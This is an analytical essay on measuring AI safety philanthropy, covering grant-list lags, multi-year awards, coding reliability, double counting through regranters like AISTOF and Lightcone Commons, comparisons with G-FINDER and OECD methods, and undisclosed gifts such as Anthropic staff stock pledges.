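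The bulletin's compiler names three grants missing from the lists: $160 million to an organisation called Resolution, more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. Together they roughly equal the total the AI fund had listed for 2026. Redwood does technical safety research, so leaving out its grant alone would noticeably lower an estimate of the technical share for that year.

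Totals for earlier years change too. In the two weeks before October 1, 2026, the cross-cutting fund's 2025 total fell from $97 million to $85 million. The compiler suspects that staff re-dated or reclassified some grants. The Long-Term Future Fund's 2026 total rose from $0.3 million to $0.69 million in two weeks when EA Funds added seven back-dated grants.

Sites that pool several funders' records add delays of their own. A user of *EA Grants Database* found that it listed no Coefficient Giving grants since September, although the funder's own pages had newer ones, and the developer then fixed the problem. A commenter on *Historical EA Funding Data 2025 Update* thought the 2025 figures were too noisy to support an opinion because they depended so much on when each funder reported.

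Because grants are published with a delay, it helps to record the date of each download. It's safest to compare years the same length of time after each one ended, for instance the 2024 grants listed in November 2025 with the 2025 grants listed in November 2026. This requires saved copies, because a live database shows only its current state.

### Awards that last several years

A database normally assigns all of a multi-year award to the year the funder made it. Longterm Wiki dates FAR.AI's $28.7 million grant to September 2025, although it funds three years of work. The table compares this method with spreading the award evenly over the three years, assuming they began in October.

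| Year | Whole award in the year it was made | Award spread over 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $28.7 million | $2.4 million |
| 2026 | $0 | $9.6 million |
| 2027 | $0 | $9.6 million |
| 2028 | $0 | $7.2 million |

If a funder makes similar awards every year, counting each grant in full when it is awarded gives nearly the same annual totals as spreading it over its term, because money from earlier awards offsets the part of new awards meant for later years. The totals differ when giving grows. Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. If they all ran for two years from January of the year they were awarded, they provided about $102 million for work in 2025, half of each year's total. If there were also $100 million of one-year governance grants in 2025, the technical share would be 61% of awards but 50% of the money available for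 that year's work. The grant lengths and the governance figure are invented, but an 11-point gap is plausible when technical grants more than tripled in a year.

Counting each grant in full in the year it was awarded shows what funders chose to support that year. Spreading the amount over the length of the grant is better for comparing money with staff, but it takes more work because Coefficient Giving often gives the length only in the grant's description, and some grants start late or get extensions.

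### AI grants filed under other programmes

Coefficient Giving files some AI safety grants under capacity building, which can distort trends as well as totals. In 2024, its capacity-building grants to FAR.AI included $2.16 million for general support, $1.8 million for events and $1.7 million for an office, the last two listed by Open Philanthropy. This $5.7 million equals about an eighth of what Coefficient Giving gave to technical safety that year.

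Someone who counted only the grants listed under the AI heading would miss these three but include FAR.AI's $28.7 million award from 2025, so part of the apparent year-to-year growth would come from how the grants were filed.

Capacity-building grants now belong to the cross-cutting fund. According to Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, the fund focuses mainly on risks from AI and bioengineering, and also supports the effective altruism movement and career changes. The bulletin counts all $85 million of the fund's 2025 grants as AI safety money, which is certainly too much. It is better to search every fund for known AI safety organisations and then read the remaining entries for AI projects.

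### General support

General support is the hardest kind of grant to classify, because the recipient decides how to use it. In 2025, Coefficient Giving awarded $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, which at the time mainly ran courses on AI safety. BlueDot has since become a grantmaker as well, with about $9 million in grants by November 2026, so a label based on what it did in 2025 may not describe how it uses the money. FAR.AI likewise announced its technical governance division less than two years into its three-year grant of April 2024.

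The usual solution is to divide general support between technical and governance work in proportion to the recipient's budget or staff. Suppose an organisation spends $14 million a year, including shared overheads, with $12 million going to technical work and $2 million to governance. It has 24 technical researchers and 8 governance researchers. A general grant of $3 million would count as 86% technical by budget and 75% by staff. Budget is the better basis for a table of funding, but staff numbers are easier to find.

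This method goes wrong when other funders restrict their money. Say the organisation's remaining $11 million came from grants restricted to technical work. Its technical programme needed another $1 million, so the other $2 million of general support paid for governance. An estimator who counts the restricted grants as technical and then divides the general grant by budget would record $13.6 million of technical work, or 97% of spending, when the true figure is 86%. The estimator should first divide the organisation's whole budget between technical and governance work, then subtract the restricted grants from each side. The remainders give the split for general support, which is one third technical in this example.

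### Reconciling Coefficient Giving's totals

Coefficient Giving has published two series of totals, and the bulletin's compiler has added up the public lists. In an earlier review, Berger gave a figure of "roughly $50 million" for technical safety research in 2024, close to the $46 million in the later letter.

| Source | 2024 | 2025 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEO letter, March 2026 | $46 million | $157 million | Technical safety |
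| Post on scaling, September 2026 | $168 million | $351 million | Technical safety, security and field-building |
| Public lists, as counted in the bulletin | Not counted | $409 million | The AI fund ($324 million) and the cross-cutting fund ($85 million) |

The September post shows that $194 million of the $409 million went to security and field-building ($351 million minus $157 million). Dividing $157 million by $409 million gives a misleading technical share of 38%, because it treats the other $252 million as all governance.

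If the three totals cover the same set of grants, the public lists consist of $157 million for technical safety, $194 million for security and field-building, and $58 million for everything else. Treating that last amount as governance gives these results:

- If security and field-building count as neither technical nor governance, the technical share is 157/215, or 73%.
- If they all count as governance, it is 157/409, or 38%.
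- If they all count as technical, it is 351/409, or 86%.

So 38% is the bottom of a range almost 50 percentage points wide. Most of the disputed money could probably be divided between technical and governance work, because much field-building trains people for one or the other, but the published totals don't show how to divide it.

The totals almost certainly don't cover the same grants. The CEO letter refers to more than 200 technical grants, while the AI fund's public list has 189 entries for 2025, including its governance grants. Grouped entries, late or withheld grants, or money from other donors could explain the difference. The letter could also be read as including grants from 2024 in the 200.

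This mismatch changes the result. If $50 million of the $351 million is missing from the public lists, then $50 million more of the listed money must belong to something else. Governance would rise from $58 million to $108 million, and the technical share would fall from 73% to 59%. With $100 million missing, the technical share would be 50%. Removing the cross-cutting fund's biosecurity grants, which are not governance work, would raise the technical share, and counting any unpublished policy grants would lower it.

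An accurate figure for this funder would require its 2025 governance total, calculated the same way as the $157 million. Without that, even someone with every public entry has to guess how much is missing. I would put more weight on the trend within the September series, where technical safety rose from 27% of the total in 2024 to 45% in 2025. That total excludes governance, so the trend is evidence about the funder's priorities but doesn't show how its funding is split between technical and governance work.

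### Coding the grants

Coding means giving each row a category under written rules. The rules should include examples and cover entries that don't include enough information to categorize. It also helps to have a column for the basis of each decision (name, description, recipient's website or budget), so that someone else can check the weakest decisions first.

A grant's name is often a poor guide to the work it funds. FAR.AI's $28.7 million award is titled "AI Safety Research and Field-building", and only the description mentions the governance team. Thomas Barnes spent a few hours on *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, working mostly from grant names, and acknowledged that it contained errors. Barnes set aside policy grants and counted all the others as technical safety funding, including forecasting and field-building. Under a stricter definition, some of that money would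 be neither technical nor governance.

Coding FAR.AI's two 2025 awards by recipient classifies all $35.3 million as technical. Coding them by purpose classifies $6.65 million as field-building and leaves $28.7 million to divide between research, training and governance. Purpose is the better basis wherever the funder states one, and when a grant is for general support, the recipient's budget is the best substitute. But grant descriptions from Open Philanthropy's older process are public summaries rather than budgets, since communications staff drafted them and the grant's investigator approved them.

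Checking a table against a funder's own totals can reveal large errors in how grants were classified. Barnes found $19 million for evaluations and benchmarks by October 2024, and Berger later put that year's spending on benchmarks for AI agents at roughly $25 million. The two figures are compatible, and the second suggests that benchmarks for AI agents received about half of that year's technical funding.

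### Agreement between coders

If two people code the same grants without consulting each other, their disagreements show where the rules are unclear. Simple percentage agreement is misleading, because two coders who both choose "technical" most of the time will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two coders classify 100 grants:

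| | Second coder: technical | Second coder: governance |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: technical | 65 | 10 |
| First coder: governance | 10 | 15 |

The two coders agree on 80 of the 100 grants, so observed agreement is 80%. Each coder calls 75% of the grants technical. By chance, both would choose technical 56.25% of the time (0.75 × 0.75) and governance 6.25% of the time (0.25 × 0.25), which makes chance agreement 62.5%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance (0.80 − 0.625 = 0.175) divided by the most there could be (1 − 0.625 = 0.375), or 0.47. Researchers often regard values above 0.6 as good and above 0.8 as very good, but these thresholds are only conventions. If each coder had called half the grants technical, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.60.

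Both coders in this example report that 75% of grants are technical, even though they disagree about a fifth of the grants. Their estimates of the technical share of money could still differ widely. Suppose the 80 agreed grants are worth $1 million each, the ten that only the first coder calls technical are worth $3 million each, and the ten that only the second calls technical are worth $500,000 each. The technical share of money is then 83% by the first coder's labels and 61% by the second's. Kappa gives every grant equal weight, so an estimator should publish the total value of the disputed grants alongside it.

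High agreement between coders doesn't prove that their labels are right. If two coders both judge grants by the recipient's reputation, they will make the same mistakes and still have a high kappa.

Language models make it easy to label every entry, even several times. Researchers have used them to classify AI companies' publications, which contain far more text than a grant entry. The main obstacle with grants is missing information, and a better model can't find a budget split that the funder never published. A model may also recognise a well-known recipient and label the grant accordingly. One test is to hide the recipient's name and see how many labels change. Agreement between two runs of the same model is weak evidence that the labels are correct, because both runs are likely to share the same errors. People still need to check a random sample and all the largest grants by hand.

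No published breakdown of AI safety funding appears to report agreement between coders, whether human or machine. Barnes's breakdown doesn't, but it comes with the full data, so a second person could code the same grants and calculate the agreement using kappa.

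## Removing money counted twice when funds regrant it

Even if every grant is labeled correctly, the technical share can be wrong because some recipients are funders themselves. When a fund regrants money it received, an estimator who adds up both funders' grant lists counts that money twice.

### The path of one dollar

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) pools money from several donors to fill urgent gaps, and makes some of its grants through Manifund, an open funding platform. Longview Philanthropy designs giving strategies for wealthy people. If a donor gives to AISTOF on Longview's advice, and AISTOF then grants the money through Manifund, five parties can report the same dollar.

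| Who | Role | Where the dollar may appear |
|---|---|---|
| Longview | Recommends the gift | Its yearly total of money "directed" |
| The donor | Pays AISTOF | A foundation's tax filing or a personal list of donations |
| AISTOF | Chooses the project | An estimate of its yearly giving |
| Manifund | Sends the money on | Its public list of grants |
| The recipient | Does the work | A funding announcement |

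The recipient still has only one dollar to spend, or slightly less after fees.

Manifund also runs Trace, a database that combines most of these kinds of record, including funders' grant lists, US tax filings and recipients' disclosures. To merge them, somebody has to notice when two entries with different names, dates or amounts describe the same gift. This is impossible for grants that a fund doesn't itemise. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Trace puts AISTOF's giving since it began at $47 million, but individually listed grants account for only 9% of that.

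### One payment or two

Some double counting happens because two organisations list the same payment. For example, Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures both list a $25.6 million award to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now also makes grants. Good Ventures gives the amount as $25,649,888 and credits Open Philanthropy with recommending the award. Anyone who combined the two funders' records would count $51.3 million.

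The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and its main donor, Jaan Tallinn, have a similar relationship. According to SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), twelve people recommended grants for Tallinn to fund, and SFF expected the round to distribute $34.92 million. Trace draws on both SFF's list of grants and Tallinn's own, so a grant from that round could appear in it twice.

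A true transfer involves two payments, one into the regranter and one out of it. According to FAR.AI's page *Grantmaking*, a $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy funds FAR.AI's own grants to academics and independent researchers. Only Open Philanthropy's entry shows where the money came from, and only FAR.AI's list shows which projects received it.

Longview recommends gifts that its clients pay themselves and also runs pooled funds that donors pay into. It directed more than $60 million to AI safety in 2025 but has not published how much went through each route. A commenter on *Historical EA Funding Data 2025 Update* pointed out a similar problem elsewhere in philanthropy, where many national giving groups send their money through organisations like GiveWell.

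A matching gift is separate money from the donation it matches, though the two can look like one gift counted twice. In 2025, SFF introduced pledges to match outside donations to a recipient, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). If an outside donor gives $100,000 and Tallinn matches it in full, the recipient gets $200,000, and both gifts belong in the table. The table should exclude a pledge until an outside donation triggers it.

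### What a repeat does to the technical share

Suppose Fund A gives $40 million to technical work, $40 million to governance work and $20 million to regranter B. B passes on all $20 million, giving $16 million to technical work and $4 million to governance. The final recipients have $56 million for technical work and $44 million for governance, so the true technical share is 56%.

An estimator adds up both funds' grants and labels the transfer to B as technical because B mostly supports researchers. The table now shows $76 million in technical grants out of $120 million, or 63%.

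Correcting the label solves only part of the problem, because the table still counts B's grants twice. If the estimator divides the transfer into $16 million for technical work and $4 million for governance, the technical share is $72 million out of $120 million, or 60%. This is still too high because B's grants are more technical than the field as a whole. Labelling the whole transfer as governance would instead give 47%.

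The formula for missing money also gives the error from double counting, with the repeated money in place of the missing money. In the first table, the repeated $20 million is a sixth of the inflated total and is labelled 100% technical, which is 44 percentage points above the true share. Counting it twice therefore overstates the technical share by just over seven points (44 ÷ 6).

Labels are especially unreliable for transfers, because a regranter's own work may differ from the work it funds. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre, as one of FAR.AI's main supporters. A coder who classified grants by recipient would label money given to that centre as governance, even if the centre regranted it for technical research.

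### Testing the bulletin's totals

The *AI safety funder bulletin* covers 13 funders. Many of its figures are estimates, and a dash means that it gives no figure.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M | Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Donors it advises |
| SFF | $35M | $64M | Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 |
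| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Not given |
| AISTOF | $15M | $40M | Several donors |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Donors and other funds |
| Long-Term Future Fund, now the Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M | Donors |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11M | Coefficient Giving and others |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | A stake in OpenAI |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Tallinn, Moskovitz, other funds and donors |
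| Astralis Foundation | — | $100M | More than a dozen donors |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | — | $10M | Jan Beckers, a tech investor |
| Sum | $566M | $1,852M | |

The compiler warns that some money may appear in more than one row, such as Coefficient Giving's support for BlueDot and AISTOF's grants through Manifund, but adds that this "shouldn't substantially change the big-picture numbers".

The BlueDot award is large, but it causes almost no double counting in 2025 because BlueDot made only $9,516 in grants that year, and only money passed on can be counted twice. AISTOF's Manifund account shows $1.75 million across 17 grants. Removing both amounts lowers the 2025 total from $566 million to about $564 million.

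Other money may also be counted twice. For example, if a Longview client gave to AISTOF on Longview's advice, the gift could be in both rows, but no published figure shows how often this happens. The next table therefore shows much worse cases. Its last column assumes that the estimator labeled the money counted twice in a way that puts its technical share 50 percentage points above or below the field's true share.

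| Money assumed to repeat | Amount | Part of the $566M | Error in technical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISTOF's grants through Manifund | $1.75M | 0.3% | 0.2 points |
| Everything from AISTOF, Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund | $22.2M | 3.9% | 2 points |
| All of that and everything from Longview | $82.2M | 14.5% | 7 points |

The last case is very unlikely, since every dollar Longview directed would have to appear in another funder's row. The compiler's statement therefore holds for the 2025 total, and almost certainly for the technical share too. Even with the 50-point difference, about $57 million would have to be counted twice to put that share off by five points. Of the funders that might be regranting money from another row, only Longview directed that much.

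Double counting matters more in a narrower estimate. If a study covered only AISTOF, Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund, its total before any correction would be $22.2 million, and the documented double counting would make up 8% of that.

Other uncertainties in the bulletin's 2025 column are larger than the documented double counting. Longview directed more than $75 million to all causes that year, so using that total instead of its AI figure would add $15 million. Astralis's 2025 entry is blank, but the foundation says it deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months, some of which may belong in 2025.

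The funders have more financial ties in 2026. Moskovitz is paying for $29 million of SFF's main round and planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, which pools money from several funders and has evaluators recommend grants. Both amounts are counted twice if Coefficient Giving's expected $1 billion includes them, which is unclear. The Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August, is putting about $2 million into the Lightcone Commons round. AISTOF had made $2.8 million in grants through Manifund by November, and BlueDot is on course to give $11 million. If all of this money is counted twice, the overlap is about $50 million, or less than 3% of the expected total.

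That amount could be too low because Lightcone Commons' funding is only partly public. The contributions in its launch announcement, including those from two anonymous donors, add up to about $24 million, but it expects to grant about $45 million in the first round. Even if the other $21 million also came from funders with their own rows, less than 4% of the 2026 total would be counted twice. Tallinn's $10 million for Lightcone Commons isn't counted twice in this table, since Tallinn has no separate row and SFF's figure covers only SFF's own round. It would be counted twice if someone added Tallinn's personal list of donations.

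### Counting at the source or at the recipient

An estimator can remove repeats in three steps:

1. Delete the extra record wherever two parties list the same payment.
2. List every transfer between funders in the table, with its amount, its date and any restrictions on its use.
3. Count each transferred dollar either at its first source or at its final recipient, and apply the same rule to every funder and year.

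A transfer between funders needs correcting only if both have rows in the bulletin's table. FAR.AI has no row, so the $12 million it received from Coefficient Giving for grantmaking appears only once, under Coefficient Giving. Adding FAR.AI's grants to the table would count that money twice.

In the Fund A example, counting at the source and counting at the recipient both give 56%. Counting at the source keeps A's $100 million and leaves out B's grants, though the estimator still needs B's list to divide the $20 million transfer between technical and governance work. Counting at the recipient leaves out the transfer and adds B's $20 million of grants to A's $80 million of direct grants.

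The two methods give different results if B doesn't pass everything on. Suppose B gives $12 million to technical work and $3 million to governance, spends $2 million on its own staff and keeps $3 million in reserve. Counting at the recipient gives $52 million of technical funding out of $95 million, or 55%. Counting at the source gives 56% if the estimator assumes that B's whole $20 million is 80% technical, like its grants. This counts the $5 million B spent on staff or kept in reserve as funding for safety work, which counting at the recipient leaves out.

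Regranting fees can significantly affect the total. Lightcone Commons charges funders 5% on top of its grants, with lower fees for those moving large amounts. At the full rate, funders would pay about $47 million for $45 million of grants. The extra $2 million should be counted when measuring what funders paid, but not what projects received.

The time lag between an award and its regranting is a bigger problem. BlueDot was awarded $25.6 million in 2025, but nearly all of its own grants date from 2026. Counting money at the source for 2025 and at the recipient for 2026 would therefore count some of the award twice, even though neither year would contain a repeat.

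BlueDot is also the final recipient of the money it spends on its own courses. Only the money it regrants is a transfer, and outsiders cannot tell how much of that came from Coefficient Giving, because BlueDot has raised $71 million in all. The practical solution is to count BlueDot's spending on its own programmes once, as field-building, and its regrants under the projects that receive them.

Money can also pass through several funds before it reaches a project. When the Long-Term Future Fund closed, it had about $3.7 million left. It set aside $2.8 million for existing applicants, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and $0.9 million to start the Transformative AI Fund. Counting at the source places all of this money in the years when donors gave it, while counting at the recipient places it in the years when projects receive grants, which could be 2026 or later.

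Lightcone Commons's own records can also include the same money twice. It gives some people a budget for immediate grants, then reimburses that budget from the first money allocated to the same project in the next round. An estimator who adds the immediate grant to the full allocation counts that grant twice.

Counting money at the recipient also requires a complete list of grants from every regranter. The Long-Term Future Fund's public database is missing about $4.9 million (14%) of the $35.5 million the fund has paid out since 2017. AISTOF publishes much less. Dropping donations to such funds and counting only the grants they publish would avoid double counting but omit the unpublished grants. It is better to count the published grants at the recipient and record the rest of the donations, minus known overheads and reserves, as one amount of unknown purpose.

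### How health and research statistics handle transfers

The G-FINDER survey, which tracks spending on research into neglected diseases, has the same problem on a larger scale. Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025) puts that spending at $4.17 billion in 2023. Much of the money goes directly to organisations developing drugs, vaccines and other products, but some goes through intermediaries, including partnerships that fund several developers.

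*Neglected Disease Research and Development* (Moran, Guzman and colleagues, 2009) describes how the first survey handled regranted money. The survey asked funders, intermediaries and developers to enter each grant they had paid or received in 2007, with an identification number and the other party's name. It excluded commitments that funders had not yet paid. Software compared the payer's and recipient's entries for each grant, and staff contacted both parties about discrepancies. The researchers used recipients' reports as a check and did not add them to the total. If the two amounts differed because of something like different financial years, the researchers kept the funder's figure.

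G-FINDER's data portal lets users count regranted money either when intermediaries receive it or when they pay it out. Policy Cures Research's *Funding flows* describes the first as the default "direct" view and the second as the "indirect" view, added in 2022. Both views include money that goes straight from funders to developers. The organisation warns that the indirect view underestimates funding because some intermediaries report few or none of their onward grants.

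The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the international guide to research and development statistics, strongly recommends collecting figures from whoever performs the research. Performers know best whether they used the money for research, how much and in which year. An organisation that passes outside money on to another performer should leave it out of its own research totals. The manual also warns against calculating a country's total by adding the research that organisations perform to the research they fund elsewhere, because the funded research is also counted by the organisation that performs it.

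Under the OECD's rules, ministries, foundations and charities should not count the cost of raising, managing and distributing research grants as research. Organisations that do the research report a grant in the years when they spend it, even if they received it earlier. When an intermediary combines money from several sources without earmarking it, statisticians may treat the intermediary as the source, though the OECD prefers them to trace the original sources.

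Counting from the funder's side is faster. The OECD's *Government budget allocations for R&D* (2015) recommends measuring government funding from budgets partly because those figures are available much sooner. For AI safety, funders' records are also far easier to obtain, since nobody surveys all the recipients.

Counting at the recipient is usually better for estimating the technical share where regranters publish their grants, because the final grant gives the most detail about the work. Counting at the source is better for finding out which donors shape the field. When both are possible, an estimator should calculate the share both ways and list the reserves, fees and late payments that account for the difference. The OECD recommends publishing such differences along with any known causes, and notes that they don't necessarily mean either measurement is wrong.

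## Allowing for donors who do not disclose their gifts

Regranting can make the total too large. Gifts that nobody publishes make it too small, and they can distort the technical share as well.

To calculate the share, an estimator needs to know how large a gift was, when the donor made it and what work it paid for. The donor's name matters less. Lightcone Commons announced contributions from two anonymous donors, for example, and those amounts can go into a table like any others. Gifts with no published amount or no published recipient are harder to include.

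### How a gift stays out of view

Most US charities file a yearly return, Form 990, with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The return gives the charity's total contributions, and an attachment called Schedule B lists the larger contributors. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024) set the usual threshold at $5,000 a year, but a charity with broad public support can leave out anyone who gave no more than 2% of its contributions. The evaluator METR reported $13,603,035 in contributions for 2024, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. If METR qualified for the 2% rule, it could have left a donor who gave $270,000 off even the confidential list.

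A charity can withhold the names on its Schedule B from the public, but it must show the amounts unless an amount would identify the donor. In practice, Flannery and Mittendorf (2025) point out in *Are Donor-Advised Funds Facilitating Opaque Giving to Politically Engaged Charities?*, public copies typically have individual donors' details redacted. Under the exceptions in the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications*, private foundations must name their contributors, and some section 527 political organisations must name anyone who gives $200 or more in a year.

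Advocacy groups often register as social welfare organisations, or 501(c)(4)s, which can lobby without limit. Since 2020, they have not had to report their donors' names even to the IRS, although they must keep a record of them and provide it if the IRS asks.

A donor-advised fund hides the link between donor and recipient. The donor puts money or shares into an account at a sponsoring charity, takes the tax deduction immediately and recommends grants later. The sponsor legally controls the money but almost always follows the recommendations. Its Form 990 lists the charities it paid but combines the grants from all its accounts. An estimator might learn that a sponsor paid an AI safety group $2 million in a year, but not how many donors recommended it. Private foundations can use these funds too. Flannery and Mittendorf explain that a foundation then names only the sponsor as its grantee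 and can still count the payment toward the roughly 5% of assets it must distribute each year.

Some donors give through a limited liability company (LLC). Unlike a foundation, an LLC doesn't have to pay out a minimum each year or file public returns. With an LLC, "transparency is voluntary", as Sarah Wolfolds of Cornell University put it in AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026). Anthropic chose this form for its new Public Benefit Fund, which is to hold 5% of the company's shares. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic says it did so because an LLC can switch between different forms of giving. It has also promised to report on the fund's activities.

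| Route | What the public can see | What stays hidden | When it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct gift to a charity | The charity's total contributions and, in principle, the size of large gifts | Donors' names | With the charity's return, about a year after its financial year ends |
| Donor-advised fund | The sponsor's total payments to each charity | Which donors recommended them | With the sponsor's return for the year it paid the charity, possibly years after the donor's gift |
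| LLC | Whatever the LLC chooses to publish | Possibly every amount, date and recipient | Perhaps only within the recipient's total |
| Gift to an advocacy group | The group's total contributions | Donors' names, even from the IRS unless it asks | With the group's return, about a year after its financial year ends |
| Private foundation | Major contributors and each grant | Little, unless it pays a donor-advised fund | With the foundation's yearly return |

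The estimated delay of about a year is based on two related organisations. The IRS received the 2023 return of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, on November 15, 2024, and the nonprofit database Cause IQ posted the figures the following January. A donation from January 2023 therefore took two years to appear in a public total. The 2022 return of the Center for AI Safety, the related charity, followed the same timetable a year earlier. On that schedule, many totals for 2025 will not appear until about January 2027.

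Gifts of shares can leave other traces. In *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Rijo (2026) found two agreements among the exhibits to Anthropic's stock market filing that let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, vote shares belonging to charities, so charities already own some Anthropic stock. Weinberg, in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, reported that the company had shown prospective investors a large non-cash expense for charitable giving, but a company-wide expense doesn't identify the causes that will benefit.

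Even the field's best-documented donors have made a transfer that is hard to trace. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who provide most of Coefficient Giving's money, moved their Anthropic stake in 2025 into a nonprofit they did not publicly name. The nonprofit may well file a return, but outsiders don't know whose return to look up.

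### Anthropic's staff and founders

Anthropic went public in November 2026 with about 5,300 employees, many of them newly rich. The company told Olson (2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*) that roughly half take part in a programme that matches donations of shares. Anthropic adds three shares for each share that longer-serving employees pledge, and one for each share that newer staff pledge.

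Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports TechCrunch's estimate that employees had pledged about $23 billion in stock, which would bring in roughly $53 billion in matches. Both figures assume a price of $95 a share. If three-to-one and one-to-one are the only match rates, about two-thirds of the pledged stock must qualify for the higher rate. The dollar amounts change daily with the share price, and at the November 23 close the pledges and matches together were worth about $70 billion instead of $76 billion.

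A pledge is a statement of what someone will give. A transfer moves shares into a donor-advised fund or another charitable vehicle. Money becomes available for AI safety work only when that fund pays a charity, so only the payment belongs in a table of grants.

Most of the staff's money has not reached that point. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 because of a lockup, a period after a listing when holders may not dispose of their stock. The lockup lasts 180 days for most holders, though it could end sooner. No public source gives the value of the shares staff have already moved into funds, or how much those funds have paid out.

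Donor-advised funds have no payout deadline, so shares can stay in them indefinitely. Ohio State News' *US regulators scramble to catch up with boom in donor-advised funds* reports an overall payout rate of around 20% a year, but says almost 40% of accounts distribute nothing in a given year. Outsiders cannot tell which ones, because sponsors do not have to report on accounts individually, as the Baker Institute's *Do Donor-Advised Funds Need More Regulation?* notes. Adam Nash, who runs Daffy, a donor-advised fund provider that works with Anthropic, told Pollard that people working in AI "are giving now". Nash could be right, but his business depends on such donors, and the account-level figures that could confirm his claim aren't public.

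Anthropic's own giving illustrates how far payments can lag behind promises. The company has promised Bay Area nonprofits $50 million through 2027, using a donor-advised fund at the San Francisco Foundation. Canelakes reports that the first $500,000, or 1%, went to four organisations. At that stage, an estimate that counted the full $50 million in 2026 would have overstated payments to charities by a factor of 100.

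The seven founders' promise is larger and less certain. They have said they will give away 80% of their equity, but the company's filing describes their pledges as voluntary and revocable. Sataua (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that they can choose the timing and the recipients, and could give through charities, private foundations or donor-advised funds. How they give will determine how much the public learns, since a private foundation has to list its grants. Their lockup lasts up to a year, with part of their stock eligible for release after about six months.

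Sataua's figure of nearly $80 billion was based on the price from Anthropic's last private funding round. At the offering price three weeks later, the same pledge was worth $112 billion, although no charity had received anything extra.

Nobody knows how much of this money will go to AI safety, or how it would divide between technical and governance work. Many of the founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, whose supporters favour AI safety but also global health and animal welfare. Charities in those other two fields are also preparing for gifts. Even a small fraction would matter to AI safety. If all $76 billion reached donor-advised funds, the funds paid out 20% in a year and 5% of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $760 million, more than the roughly $566 million that all the funders in the *AI safety funder bulletin* together gave in 2025. The 5% is invented,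 and the 20% is an average payout rate that may not apply to these donors.

The lockups at least limit the problem for earlier years. Staff pledges can't have added much to AI safety budgets in 2025 or 2026 if staff still hold most of the shares.

### Which way hidden gifts push the share

If donors hide policy gifts more often than research gifts, counts of disclosed gifts overstate the technical share. Coefficient Giving does not disclose some politically sensitive grants, which suggests that donors do hide policy gifts more often, and research on donor-advised funds in general suggests the same.

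Flannery and Mittendorf used the electronic tax returns of US public charities from 2020 to 2022, with 721,181 yearly observations of charities that did not sponsor donor-advised funds. They called a charity politically engaged if lobbying made up more than 1% of its budget, or if it had ties to electoral politics, usually through an affiliated group. Sponsors of donor-advised funds gave to these charities at nearly 1.7 times the rate of other sources. The rate was higher among sponsors that received more of their revenue from private foundations, whose grants would otherwise have been public. They suggest that some foundation donors use the funds to avoid disclosure. Another possible explanation is that foundations interested in policy also happen to like donor-advised funds.

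Even if the same ratio held in AI safety, it would not change the technical share much. Suppose that the visible money is 50% technical, 10% for politically engaged groups and 40% for other governance work, and that a quarter of all money is hidden. At 1.7 times the visible rate, politically engaged groups would receive 17% of the hidden money. If the rest were split between technical and other governance work in the same proportion as the visible money, 46% of the hidden money would be technical. The true technical share would then be 49%, one point below the visible share.

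The actual bias could be larger, because the study covers gifts to charities but not gifts made directly to 501(c)(4) advocacy groups. According to a post in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, various grantmakers fund only or mainly charities, so individuals who can give to advocacy groups may find better opportunities there. Donors who follow that reasoning will send governance money to the groups with the weakest disclosure rules. The post offers advice and doesn't measure what donors do.

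Some political gifts are public. Section 527 groups have to name their contributors, and Anthropic announced its own donations to a policy advocacy group. Anthropic also says that the Public Benefit Fund, an LLC, will not use any of its shares for lobbying or political giving, so if the fund ever supports AI safety without listing its grants, those grants are unlikely to pay for lobbying. "Politically engaged" is also a much narrower category than "governance". A think tank that studies compute policy but never lobbies does governance work, yet it would count as unengaged.

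AI company staff who prefer to fund technical research would create the opposite bias. They know that work best and can judge a proposal themselves, and they may be reluctant to pay for campaigns to regulate their employer. If their gifts are mostly technical and mostly unlisted, the counted technical share is too low.

There seems to be no published data on whether Anthropic employees prefer to fund technical work. Anthropic does its safety and interpretability research inside the company, so employees who see that work well funded may decide that outside governance groups need their money more. Donors may also want privacy whatever they fund, because talking about a gift can draw public criticism. Olson reports that a former White House official publicly attacked Amodei over a 2010 blog post in which Amodei had explained a charitable donation.

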